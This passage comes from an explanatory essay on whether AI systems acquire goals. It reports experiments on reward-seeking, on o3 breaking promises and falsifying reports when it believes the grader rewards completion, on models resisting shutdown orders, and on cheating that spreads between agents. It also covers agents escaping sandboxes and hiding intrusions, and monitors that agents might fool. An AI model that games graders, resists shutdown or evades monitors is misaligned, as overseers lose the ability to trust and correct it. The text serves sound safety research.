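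The coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues, in which only the further-trained model clearly favoured one outcome, is closer to a direct test of preferences. Neither experiment supports the idea that prediction alone produces a lasting goal. However, both used short prompts and only let the models write, so they would not have detected a goal that affects behaviour only when a model can act.

These experiments also don't show whether base models pick up human drives from the text they imitate, though Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible. To test this, researchers would need to put a base model in a situation where a person would feel the drive, such as a threat to its survival, and vary the character it plays.

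### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reinforcement learning requires a grader, which for language models is usually an automated process that scores their outputs. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act alike, just as seeking exits and seeking green doors look the same in a maze where every exit has a green door.

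In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research call the second tendency reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it has some representation of its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They measure this by changing those beliefs and observing what the model does.

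One experiment uses two copies of a model, each trained on roughly 9,000 invented documents, such as memos, blog posts and academic papers. In one copy's documents, graders reward single quotation marks in Python code, while users prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Python treats both styles the same way, so neither makes a program work better. The documents describe what graders and users want but not how AI models respond, because the model might simply imitate such a description.

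Let R₁ be the share of programs in which the first copy uses single quotation marks, and R₂ the share for the second copy. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

A positive number means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative number means that it sides with users.

The documents have to describe both the grader's preferences and the users', because a model that has the goal of pleasing users might otherwise assume that they like the grader's style. Training on documents also works better than stating the preferences in a prompt, because a model may recognise the prompt as a test. When one prompt said that a grader and a user preferred different styles, GPT-5.5 concluded that it was being tested and wrote the code in the user's style.

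Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leaders. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They think this version learned its role less thoroughly, and note that the original model already favoured graders.

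### Reward-seeking during one training run

They then tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when it disagreed with users, OpenAI's leaders or, as a control, European Union law. When the disagreement did not involve the grader, the results changed much less. The training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not just to authority in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on some other tasks, including longer ones in which the model worked as an agent.

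Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, while the other set swapped the two preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in log-odds |
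|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In a second test, the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports. Beliefs about the grader again had a small effect on the early version and a large effect on the late one.

These results are evidence against the claim that reward only strengthens habits. A habit of finishing tasks at any cost would have led the late version to break its promise whichever documents it had learned from. Pursuing the task too hard would also have led it to break the promise in both cases, because the task was identical. The model's belief about what would earn a reward differed between the two cases.

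It is harder to rule out that the model was imitating a role. Much of the writing about AI features machines that care only about reward, and reinforcement learning might have strengthened the model's tendency to imitate them. But all four versions came from the same training run, so imitation of text alone cannot explain why the later versions responded more to the grader.

The experiments also do not show that the model has a lasting goal. Each trial was a single task, and a model could seek a high score on every task while having no goal between tasks, just as a chess engine has no goal between games. Højmark and colleagues' definition also includes both models that seek approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other aim. Only the second kind would have a reason to stop pleasing graders once the graders had no power over it.

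### How widely the result applies

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a course project on one model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model seek reward. The amount of training or the kinds of task may matter.

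Training that rewards cheating seems to make models respond much more strongly to what they believe a grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. When they changed its beliefs about which coding style the grader preferred, its use of that style changed by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 points for the original model. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the figure rose from 2 to 15 points.

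A model may also respond to its grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues describe work by Anthropic that looked for signs of this in models' internal activity. A monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. Anthropic's researchers also suppressed the internal pattern that represented the grader in Claude Fable 5. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the pattern was affecting what it did.

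Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* places current AI systems somewhere between having habits and having a definite goal. It describes their score-chasing, such as playing down problems in their work, as "still somewhat incoherent", but argues that this behaviour increasingly resembles a general motive to do well in training and evaluations. If so, how many situations a model chases scores in matters less than whether one change in its beliefs alters its behaviour in all of them. Højmark and colleagues found that changes in a model's beliefs altered both its coding style and its honesty, though not equally on every task.

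### Why varied training might spread one motive

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to help researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. In one such argument, Højmark and colleagues note that following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments, so they expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely on this strategy more. Varied training could strengthen the effect.

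The reasoning resembles the argument that varied tasks favour planning. Suppose a company trains a model for 10,000 rounds, divided evenly among different kinds of task. With ten kinds, a trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 rounds of practice, but with 10,000 kinds it gets only one. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can be useful in every round, however many kinds of task there are.

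porby reached the opposite conclusion about text, that training a base model on more varied material leaves room for fewer preferences. Reinforcement learning tasks also vary, but they all have a grader, so a preference for getting high scores from the grader can fit all of them.

Training on varied tasks also favours general skills such as arithmetic and careful reading. Seeking reward has an advantage over doing the task as intended only if it earns more reward, for example because the grader makes mistakes or because working out what the grader rewards helps the model learn faster. Better graders would remove part of that advantage. Researchers could test this by training two identical models on the same varied tasks, one with accurate graders and one with faulty graders, and applying Højmark and colleagues' method to both.

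Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's training history affects the goals it pursues in unfamiliar environments. They trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of one or more tasks, then observed them in more than 250 new environments. Salient features strongly influenced what the agents did there. This suggests that an agent in the maze example is more likely to learn to seek the green door if the door is easier to notice than the exit. Tests and scores are prominent features of many tasks used to train language models, so they might shape a model's goals in the same way.

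### Orders to shut down during a task

A model that can act can do things that a model answering questions cannot, such as ignore an order to stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of mathematics problems. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it kept answering problems after it should have shut down.

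The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88–95% of trials. The experimenters then made it clearer that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the work, and Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials. When they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, it resisted in 2%.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that, because nothing important was at stake in the experiment, these results do not show that a model would resist shutdown if doing so meant causing serious harm. It also suggests that most of the results for the 12 models other than Grok 4 are evidence against widespread resistance.

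The fall from 67% to 2% fits a model that pursues its task too hard when its instructions seem to conflict. If Grok 4 had a strong and lasting goal of staying in operation, a clearer order would not remove its reason to resist, although it might obey if it suspected a test. The remaining 2% still matters, because a company that gave 100,000 such orders would have about 2,000 failures.

The changes in wording do not test whether the models were imitating a role. To test that, the experimenters would need to keep the order the same and change the character, for example by describing the model as a machine fighting for its life in one version and as an office assistant near the end of a shift in another.

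### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in a group can also pick up aims from what they see other agents do. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026). Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

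Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a sentence in their instructions said that the system accepted any program that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

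Other OpenAI models followed the same pattern to different degrees. GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of trials when the record held no accepted cheat and in 86% when it held one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. But the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

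Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may infer from an accepted cheat that cheating is allowed, or they may learn from it a method that works. The evidence supports both. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted, which suggests that permission matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats still broke the rule.

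To test whether the effect lasted, Vaid gave agents a second problem and a new, empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on the text of the conversation.

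Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each network. Every agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The models' parameters never changed, so seeing a cheat could not have given them a new goal that lasted beyond the conversation. But the experiments do not rule out a goal that the models already had from training. A model that already had the goal of getting high scores would also cheat more often after learning that the system accepted cheating, and less often in a new conversation without that information.

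The effect of one sentence about acceptance suggests that some agents took their task to be "pass the tests" and pursued it too hard. Other results look more like imitation. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when Vaid presented it as a teammate's work, but only 72 of 84 did so when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. Vaid compares this with research showing that people more readily break a rule when they see others break it with approval.

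Warnings from honest teammates also greatly reduced cheating, although every agent's instructions already contained the rule. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating after a warning.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a first cheat would arise in ordinary work.

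### What incidents can add

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done behaved much worse than any agent in Vaid's experiments. If Bengio is right that imitation and reinforcement learning cause such incidents, the incidents could become more serious as models improve, because larger models with more training are better at finding actions that serve their goals.

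Any of the three causes could explain the incident. An agent with a lasting goal would hide its actions to avoid correction. An agent that only wanted to complete the test would hide them because it might not get a good result if it were discovered. An agent imitating human hackers would hide them because hackers usually do. Incidents show how much damage agents can do outside an artificial test, but they don't include a comparison group in which the same agents had a different task, role or belief.

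The shutdown and cheating experiments have comparison groups, but the leading models in them had already gone through further training. The experiments therefore cannot show whether acting in an environment adds goals or only reveals the effects of that training. To find out, researchers would need to test a base model acting through the same software.

### An experiment to tell the causes apart

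Researchers could train two new versions of one base model, one to imitate recorded solutions to a set of tasks and the other by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. All three models would then work as agents with the same scaffold and tools. If the base model behaved as badly as the others, further training could not be the main cause. If only the version trained by reinforcement learning behaved badly, working as an agent would not be enough to explain the behavior.

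Each agent would do a series of jobs in separate conversations, with no memory of earlier jobs. During each job, it could spend some of its time increasing a computing allowance. The extra computing would arrive too late for the current job but help with later ones, so an agent that cared only about the current job would ignore the allowance. The researchers could then change one condition at a time.

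| Change | If the agent has a lasting goal | If it pursues the task too hard | If it imitates a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current job ends early, but the agent keeps running | It still enlarges the allowance | It stops | It does what the character would do |
| The allowance expires after the current job | It ignores the allowance | It ignores the allowance, as before | It changes only if the character would care |
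| The prompt describes a different character | It changes little | It changes little | It changes a great deal |

The researchers could teach the agents about the allowance through invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did with graders. One copy of each version would learn that the allowance carries over to later jobs, and another would learn that it expires. If 40% of agents enlarged the allowance when they believed it would carry over, and 38% did so when they believed it would expire, their behavior would look like a habit or a role. If the figures were 40% and 3%, and changing the character made little difference, a lasting goal would be the best explanation.

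The experiment would need many trials to find a goal that rarely affects behaviour. Vaid typically used 84 agents in each condition. If a goal affected 2% of trials, the chance of seeing no sign of it would be 18% in 84 trials, but only 0.03% in 400.

A model with a lasting goal might also recognise the test and leave the allowance alone. To see how often this happens, the researchers could include a version they had trained to accumulate computing power over many jobs and to hide that it was doing so. If the experiment failed to detect the goal in that version, finding no goal in the others would be little evidence that they lacked one.

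## Whether users and competition turn goal-free systems into agents

Even if researchers test a predictor thoroughly and find no goal in it, users can still give the system a goal by writing a short program that queries the predictor for the action that would work best and then carries it out. Companies have commercial reasons to write such programs, so a system built on a goal-free model may not stay goal-free for long.

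### A predictor that runs a shop

The owner of an online shop wants to sell more mugs. She writes a scaffold that lists several possible actions every Monday and queries a predictor for the probability that each one will bring the week's sales above $10,000. In the first week, the predictor gives 20% for doing nothing, 35% for a discount and 40% for an email to past customers. The scaffold sends the email and, a week later, records sales of only $9,000. With this result in its context, the predictor gives 25% for another email and 38% for a discount, so the scaffold offers the discount.

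Neither the predictor, which estimates probabilities, nor the scaffold, which follows a fixed rule, has a goal. But the whole system chooses actions that lead to higher sales, which makes it goal-directed. If a competitor cuts its prices, the system will look for another way to increase sales. Shah (2019) argues in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that intelligent systems need not have goals, but agrees in the discussion below the essay that a question can supply one. A program that only proves statements by logic has no goal, but using it to find the action that maximises some quantity produces goal-directed behaviour.

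The period that a question covers determines whether the system has a reason to improve itself. Suppose that upgrading the forecasting software would close the shop for a day and lose $500 of sales, but add $50 a week afterwards. The upgrade scores −$500 if the scaffold's question is about this week's sales, but 51 × $50 − $500 = $2,050 if it is about the year's, in which case the scaffold may choose it. By changing "week" to "year", the owner gives the system the same reason to improve itself that Omohundro's chess robot has.

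This system keeps some of the predictor's safety properties. The predictor gains nothing from giving a false answer about an action, and it keeps no memory except what the scaffold records. The owner can read the question, the list of actions and the record of results, and can change the goal by editing one line.

The predictor's honesty protects customers only if the scaffold asks it the right questions. If the list of possible actions includes posting fake reviews, an honest predictor might give that action 55%, and the scaffold would post them, even though the predictor would have identified the reviews as deceptive if asked. Similarly, the predictor has no reason to resist being switched off, but the scaffold might move the program to a computer that the owner cannot control if that raised the forecast for the year's sales.

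The estimates for the chosen actions are also less accurate, because the scaffold picks whichever action has the highest estimate. Suppose 100 actions each have a true 30% chance of success, and the predictor's errors are spread evenly between −10 and +10 percentage points. On average, the highest estimate will be almost 40%. A predictor that is right on average will therefore overestimate the chances of success of the actions that the scaffold carries out. If its estimates of harm have similar errors, choosing the action that looks safest will favour actions whose danger the predictor has underestimated.

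A person can fill the same role as a scaffold by acting on a system's outputs. Drivers who follow a navigation program's directions change the traffic it is forecasting, and can make that traffic worse by all taking the same shortcut. Genewein and colleagues therefore count a question-answering system as an agent whose only actions are its answers, provided the world it operates in persists between questions. This use of "agent" is broader than in the rest of the debate, since the system may have no preference about what people do with its answers.

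A tool might also recommend that its user turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that anyone who asks an AI for the best plan already has an unusually effective resource, the AI itself. Even without any wish for power, the shop's predictor might correctly report that sales would rise most if software set the prices every minute without waiting for the owner.

### Branwen's case for agents

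In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools and outcompete them commercially. The commercial argument starts with customers, who would rather reach their destination than get good directions, and would rather have the profit than advice on which shares to buy. Human involvement also slows the work down, so the faster a company's AI gets, the more the company gains by taking people out of the work.

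People may eventually make the results worse as well. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, the programs were doing most of the playing and people were choosing among their suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because a person on the other team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. After that, people mainly prepared openings before the game.

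Branwen's argument about intelligence is that learning itself involves choices. A system can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each and which experiment to run next. Suppose a chemical changes colour at one of 1,024 temperatures and the system has to find out which. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, each test rules out half of that range, and ten tests are enough. If it tested temperatures at random, it would need roughly a thousand tests to be about as precise.

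For some tasks, a fixed dataset may contain almost nothing useful. A collection of random robot arm movements would probably include no successful grips, so a system trained on it could not learn to pick something up. A robot that tries its best guess, sees the result and tries again can improve. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and reached professional level, but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

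Branwen adds that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This argument compares ideal systems and leaves out what it takes to build and train them. Branwen accepts that agents can be harder to build and need much more computing power to train, and that laws or fear of rare disasters could slow their adoption.

Many of Branwen's examples also require much less than a lasting goal. One is attention, the mechanism a network uses to focus on the relevant parts of its input. Base models use it, though they are trained only to predict. Another example, the search for the right temperature, can be a fixed procedure that ends after ten tests. These examples show that choosing what to compute is valuable, and designers of goal-free systems can accept that.

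Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a good predictor can also help choose experiments, because its probabilities can be used to calculate how much each experiment would reveal. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If one gives a particular result a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, the experiment yields about 0.53 bits of information on average, where one bit would settle the question. If the chances are 60% and 50%, it yields less than 0.01 bits. A scaffold could run the first experiment after the guardrail had checked it for harm. But Bengio accepts that this scaffold and predictor would together form an agent whose goal is to learn.

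The research tests by Jaffe and Sherburn support Branwen's commercial argument more than the one about intelligence, since working as a single agent made a model cheaper to run but no better at choosing experiments. Reinforcement learning, however, has clearly made models more capable. A developer who gave up both agents and reinforcement learning would have higher running costs and a less capable model.

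### Which decisions leaders would hand over

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind reach a similar conclusion in 2026. They accept that AI could become superhuman without being an agent, but they expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous agents. Human feedback is slow and expensive, both in training and in later supervision, which creates pressure to do without it. With less correction, an agent also relies more on whatever objectives it has learned, which makes hidden goals more dangerous.

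Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions, which may have to be made faster than any person can make them, from strategic ones. A defence system might need to respond to an attack within seconds, but its owners could take months to decide what it should protect. With superintelligent advisers, leaders could choose among excellent options "deliberated at a human pace". Drexler therefore finds the arguments for handing strategy to AI "surprisingly weak".

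How weak they are depends on how long the rest of the work takes. If a board spends a week choosing a plan that takes a year to carry out, letting AI choose would save about 2% of the time. But if AI can carry out the plan in a day, the board's week is seven-eighths of the total time. A company whose rivals had removed that week would be under pressure to do the same. Drexler's distinction protects human control most where the work is physically slow, as in building factories, and least in software and finance.

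Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* proposes that organisations run large projects much as in his wing-design example. Competing models would propose and criticise plans, people would choose among them, and specialised systems would carry out the chosen plan in parts, each with its own budget and limits. Large human projects already work this way; no single person understood every part of the spacecraft that reached the Moon.

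This makes a good case that agents with open-ended goals are unnecessary, but not that people won't build them. Drexler had already conceded in 2023 that they probably would. Leaders may also keep the right to decide without using it. A board that always approves the top-ranked plan, for example, has handed over its strategy even if it formally makes the decision. Branwen saw signs that the pilots who supervised American military drones were becoming "rubberstamps", because the programme had grown faster than the air force could hire pilots.

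Shah and the AI theorist Wei Dai disagree about whether the danger of goal-directed agents would discourage companies from building them. Dai wrote that such agents are economically efficient "for free", and that competitive pressure might make safer designs more like them. Shah replied that a system that might cause a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and hoped to convince everyone who matters of that risk.

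Users who understand the risk of an agent may still choose to use it if other people would bear the losses. Suppose that an agent saves a company $10 million a year but has a 1% annual chance of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, so society would be better off without the agent. But if the company is worth $500 million, it cannot lose more than that, and its own expected loss is only $5 million a year. The company therefore still profits from using the agent, even if it estimates the risk perfectly.

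### From chat to agents in 2025 and 2026

Developers have largely done what Branwen predicted. In April 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours recalled that a year or two earlier, even very knowledgeable models had struggled to navigate a web page, and that getting them to take useful actions had taken a lot of extra training. Companies paid for that training because agents make business sense and users want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It. AI also completes a growing share of Anthropic's research with little supervision, which is part of the same shift.

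Agents have finished projects that would be impractical in a chat window. Genewein and colleagues list several from 2026. AI translated Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. It also found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that could give a user unauthorised control of a computer, and drafted repairs. They also list a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours.

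The Bun translation suits an agent because an agent can run the tests itself and use the error messages to make corrections. If a chat model translated 500 lines in each reply, the job would take 1,000 replies. A person who spent ten minutes copying and testing each one would need about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, not counting the time to correct errors.

In all these projects, people set the aim and the work ended when it was met. This fits Drexler's view that "agentic" workflows mostly organise bounded tasks and do not need systems with aims of their own. So far, the market has rewarded the ability to act for a long time without supervision, but has given companies much less reason to want systems whose goals outlast the job. This distinction will matter less as jobs get longer, because an agent that manages a shop for a year has time to benefit from more resources and better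 software.

### What autonomy costs in errors

Errors accumulate when nobody checks each step. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the job, it will finish a 100-step job correctly only 37% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, its success rate rises to about 90%. Agents are therefore most useful where they can easily test their own work, as in programming, and less useful where mistakes are hard to notice or undo.

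Speed also leaves people less time to correct a mistake. Branwen cites Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system lost money faster than its staff could work out what was wrong. No firm in that business could have people approve each trade and stay profitable. Human supervisors also make mistakes. Branwen notes that human error causes most airline accidents, and doubts that pilots overseeing an autopilot clearly make flights safer.

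Some of the harm from agents falls on people who never chose to use one. Be Giant reports that models under test have escaped their isolated environments and hacked into other organisations. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September 2026. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

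According to Genewein and colleagues, such failures follow a pattern in which a company gives a group of agents a goal, plenty of computing power and an automatic evaluator. When ordinary methods fail, the agents try unusual ones, and the evaluator misses the problem because its designers did not anticipate it. In a study by Paglieri and colleagues, agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group.

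Without being asked, other agents in the study pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think the agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters. This suggests that companies could recover some of the safety they lose by removing people, though only if the monitoring agents resist persuasion and do not collude.

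### Agents built on Scientist AI

Wiblin writes that, until recently, the main practical objection to Scientist AI was that people want agents and Scientist AI was not one. Bengio now plans to meet that demand by building an agent from the predictor. A scaffold would query the predictor for the probability that an action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use those probabilities to choose what to do.

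This is the shop's program with a second condition. Fake reviews might have a 55% chance of reaching the sales target but only a 5% chance of reaching it without deceiving anyone. The email might have a 40% chance of reaching the target and a 39% chance of reaching it honestly, so the scaffold would send the email. The agent would still need a guardrail that rejects actions above a fixed level of risk, because an action with a 60% chance of success and an independent 10% chance of serious harm would score 54% on the combined question and beat the email.

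The main difficulty is that the guardrail can make mistakes. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if developers trained the part that chooses actions separately from the guardrail, it could learn to find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. He proposes using one network both to choose actions and to check them, and training it not to strongly favor actions when its estimates of harm are unreliable. The network would also estimate how reliable each answer is, and the guardrail would reject an action when that reliability was low.

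Bengio expects the agent to have the same kind of mathematical guarantee as the predictor, but the theorem he and his colleagues published in July 2026 does not cover agents. The plan also changes what "goal-free" means, because the product would pursue whatever goal its user gave it, even though the network would have no goal of its own. If the guarantee holds, the plan would protect people from hidden goals, but they could no longer hope that advanced AI would be too passive to drive a take-off.

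LawZero's first product will be a guardrail for other companies' agents. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Companies already monitor their agents, but Bengio sees weaknesses in the usual methods. A small monitor may be easy for a clever agent to fool, and a large language model used as a monitor may have hidden goals. Wiblin estimates that training an equally capable Scientist AI as a monitor would roughly double the computing power needed. Bengio thinks a monitor that specialises in predicting harm could be smaller.

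LawZero has very little money compared with the companies it hopes to influence. By April 2026 it had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists, and Bengio expected government funding to bring the total into the hundreds of millions. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions, and the leading companies were together spending hundreds of billions on computing facilities and training.

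Bengio thinks Scientist AI could be more capable than current models because its training rewards consistent reasoning about causes. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably invest in a better method. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they already do. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the race might be more willing to try it. A cheap, small-scale test would be better evidence than either man's guess, and LawZero plans to run one.

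### Whether rules could hold the line

A law against turning tools into agents would be hard to enforce, because the shop owner's scaffold could be a few dozen lines of code. *Keep the Future Human* proposes limiting computing power. Regulators could also control access to the most capable models, require approval before software can move money or run other computers, or make companies insure against the full damage their agents might do. In the earlier example, insurance at a fair price would cost $50 million a year, so the company would no longer gain by using the agent.

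Any country that adopts such rules alone may lose business to countries that do not. Genewein and colleagues think harmonised international rules would be hard to achieve and perhaps unrealistic, but that a serious accident could change what voters and governments will accept. Bengio suggests starting with a coalition of countries that agree to develop AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share the benefits. Their treaty would include verification so that members would not have to trust one another.

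Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* gives a reason why rivals might agree to cooperate. It assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount to a country. Suppose that AI could multiply the world's resources by 1,000, and that a country with half of them could either cooperate and keep that share or race for 90%. The growth from cooperating is worth ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, while the larger share adds only ln 1.8 ≈ 0.6. Even if losing the race left the country where it started, racing would make sense only with a better than 92% chance of winning. Governments that care about power over their rivals, rather than wealth, would calculate differently.

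Delaying agents could also make their arrival more abrupt. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that language models that can plan but not act would speed up progress once agents did arrive. If planning tools improved for five years under a ban on agents, the first person to break the ban would get all five years of progress at once. The post considers whether people should therefore speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools. That would give up the head start that Drexler wants to use for building defences. Which risk is greater depends on whether people would spend those five years on defence.

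Several kinds of evidence would show whether goal-free systems were turning into agents. Companies could report how many actions their systems take between one human decision and the next. If that number kept rising in countries with strict rules, the rules would be failing. Researchers could also compare the profits of companies that let AI act alone with those of similar companies that don't, to measure how much profit a company gives up by keeping people involved.

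Regulators could also test whether human approval is a meaningful check by slipping harmful proposals in among the real ones. If supervisors stopped 95 out of 100, people would still be making decisions, but if they stopped only five, the company would be running an agent despite the approval step.
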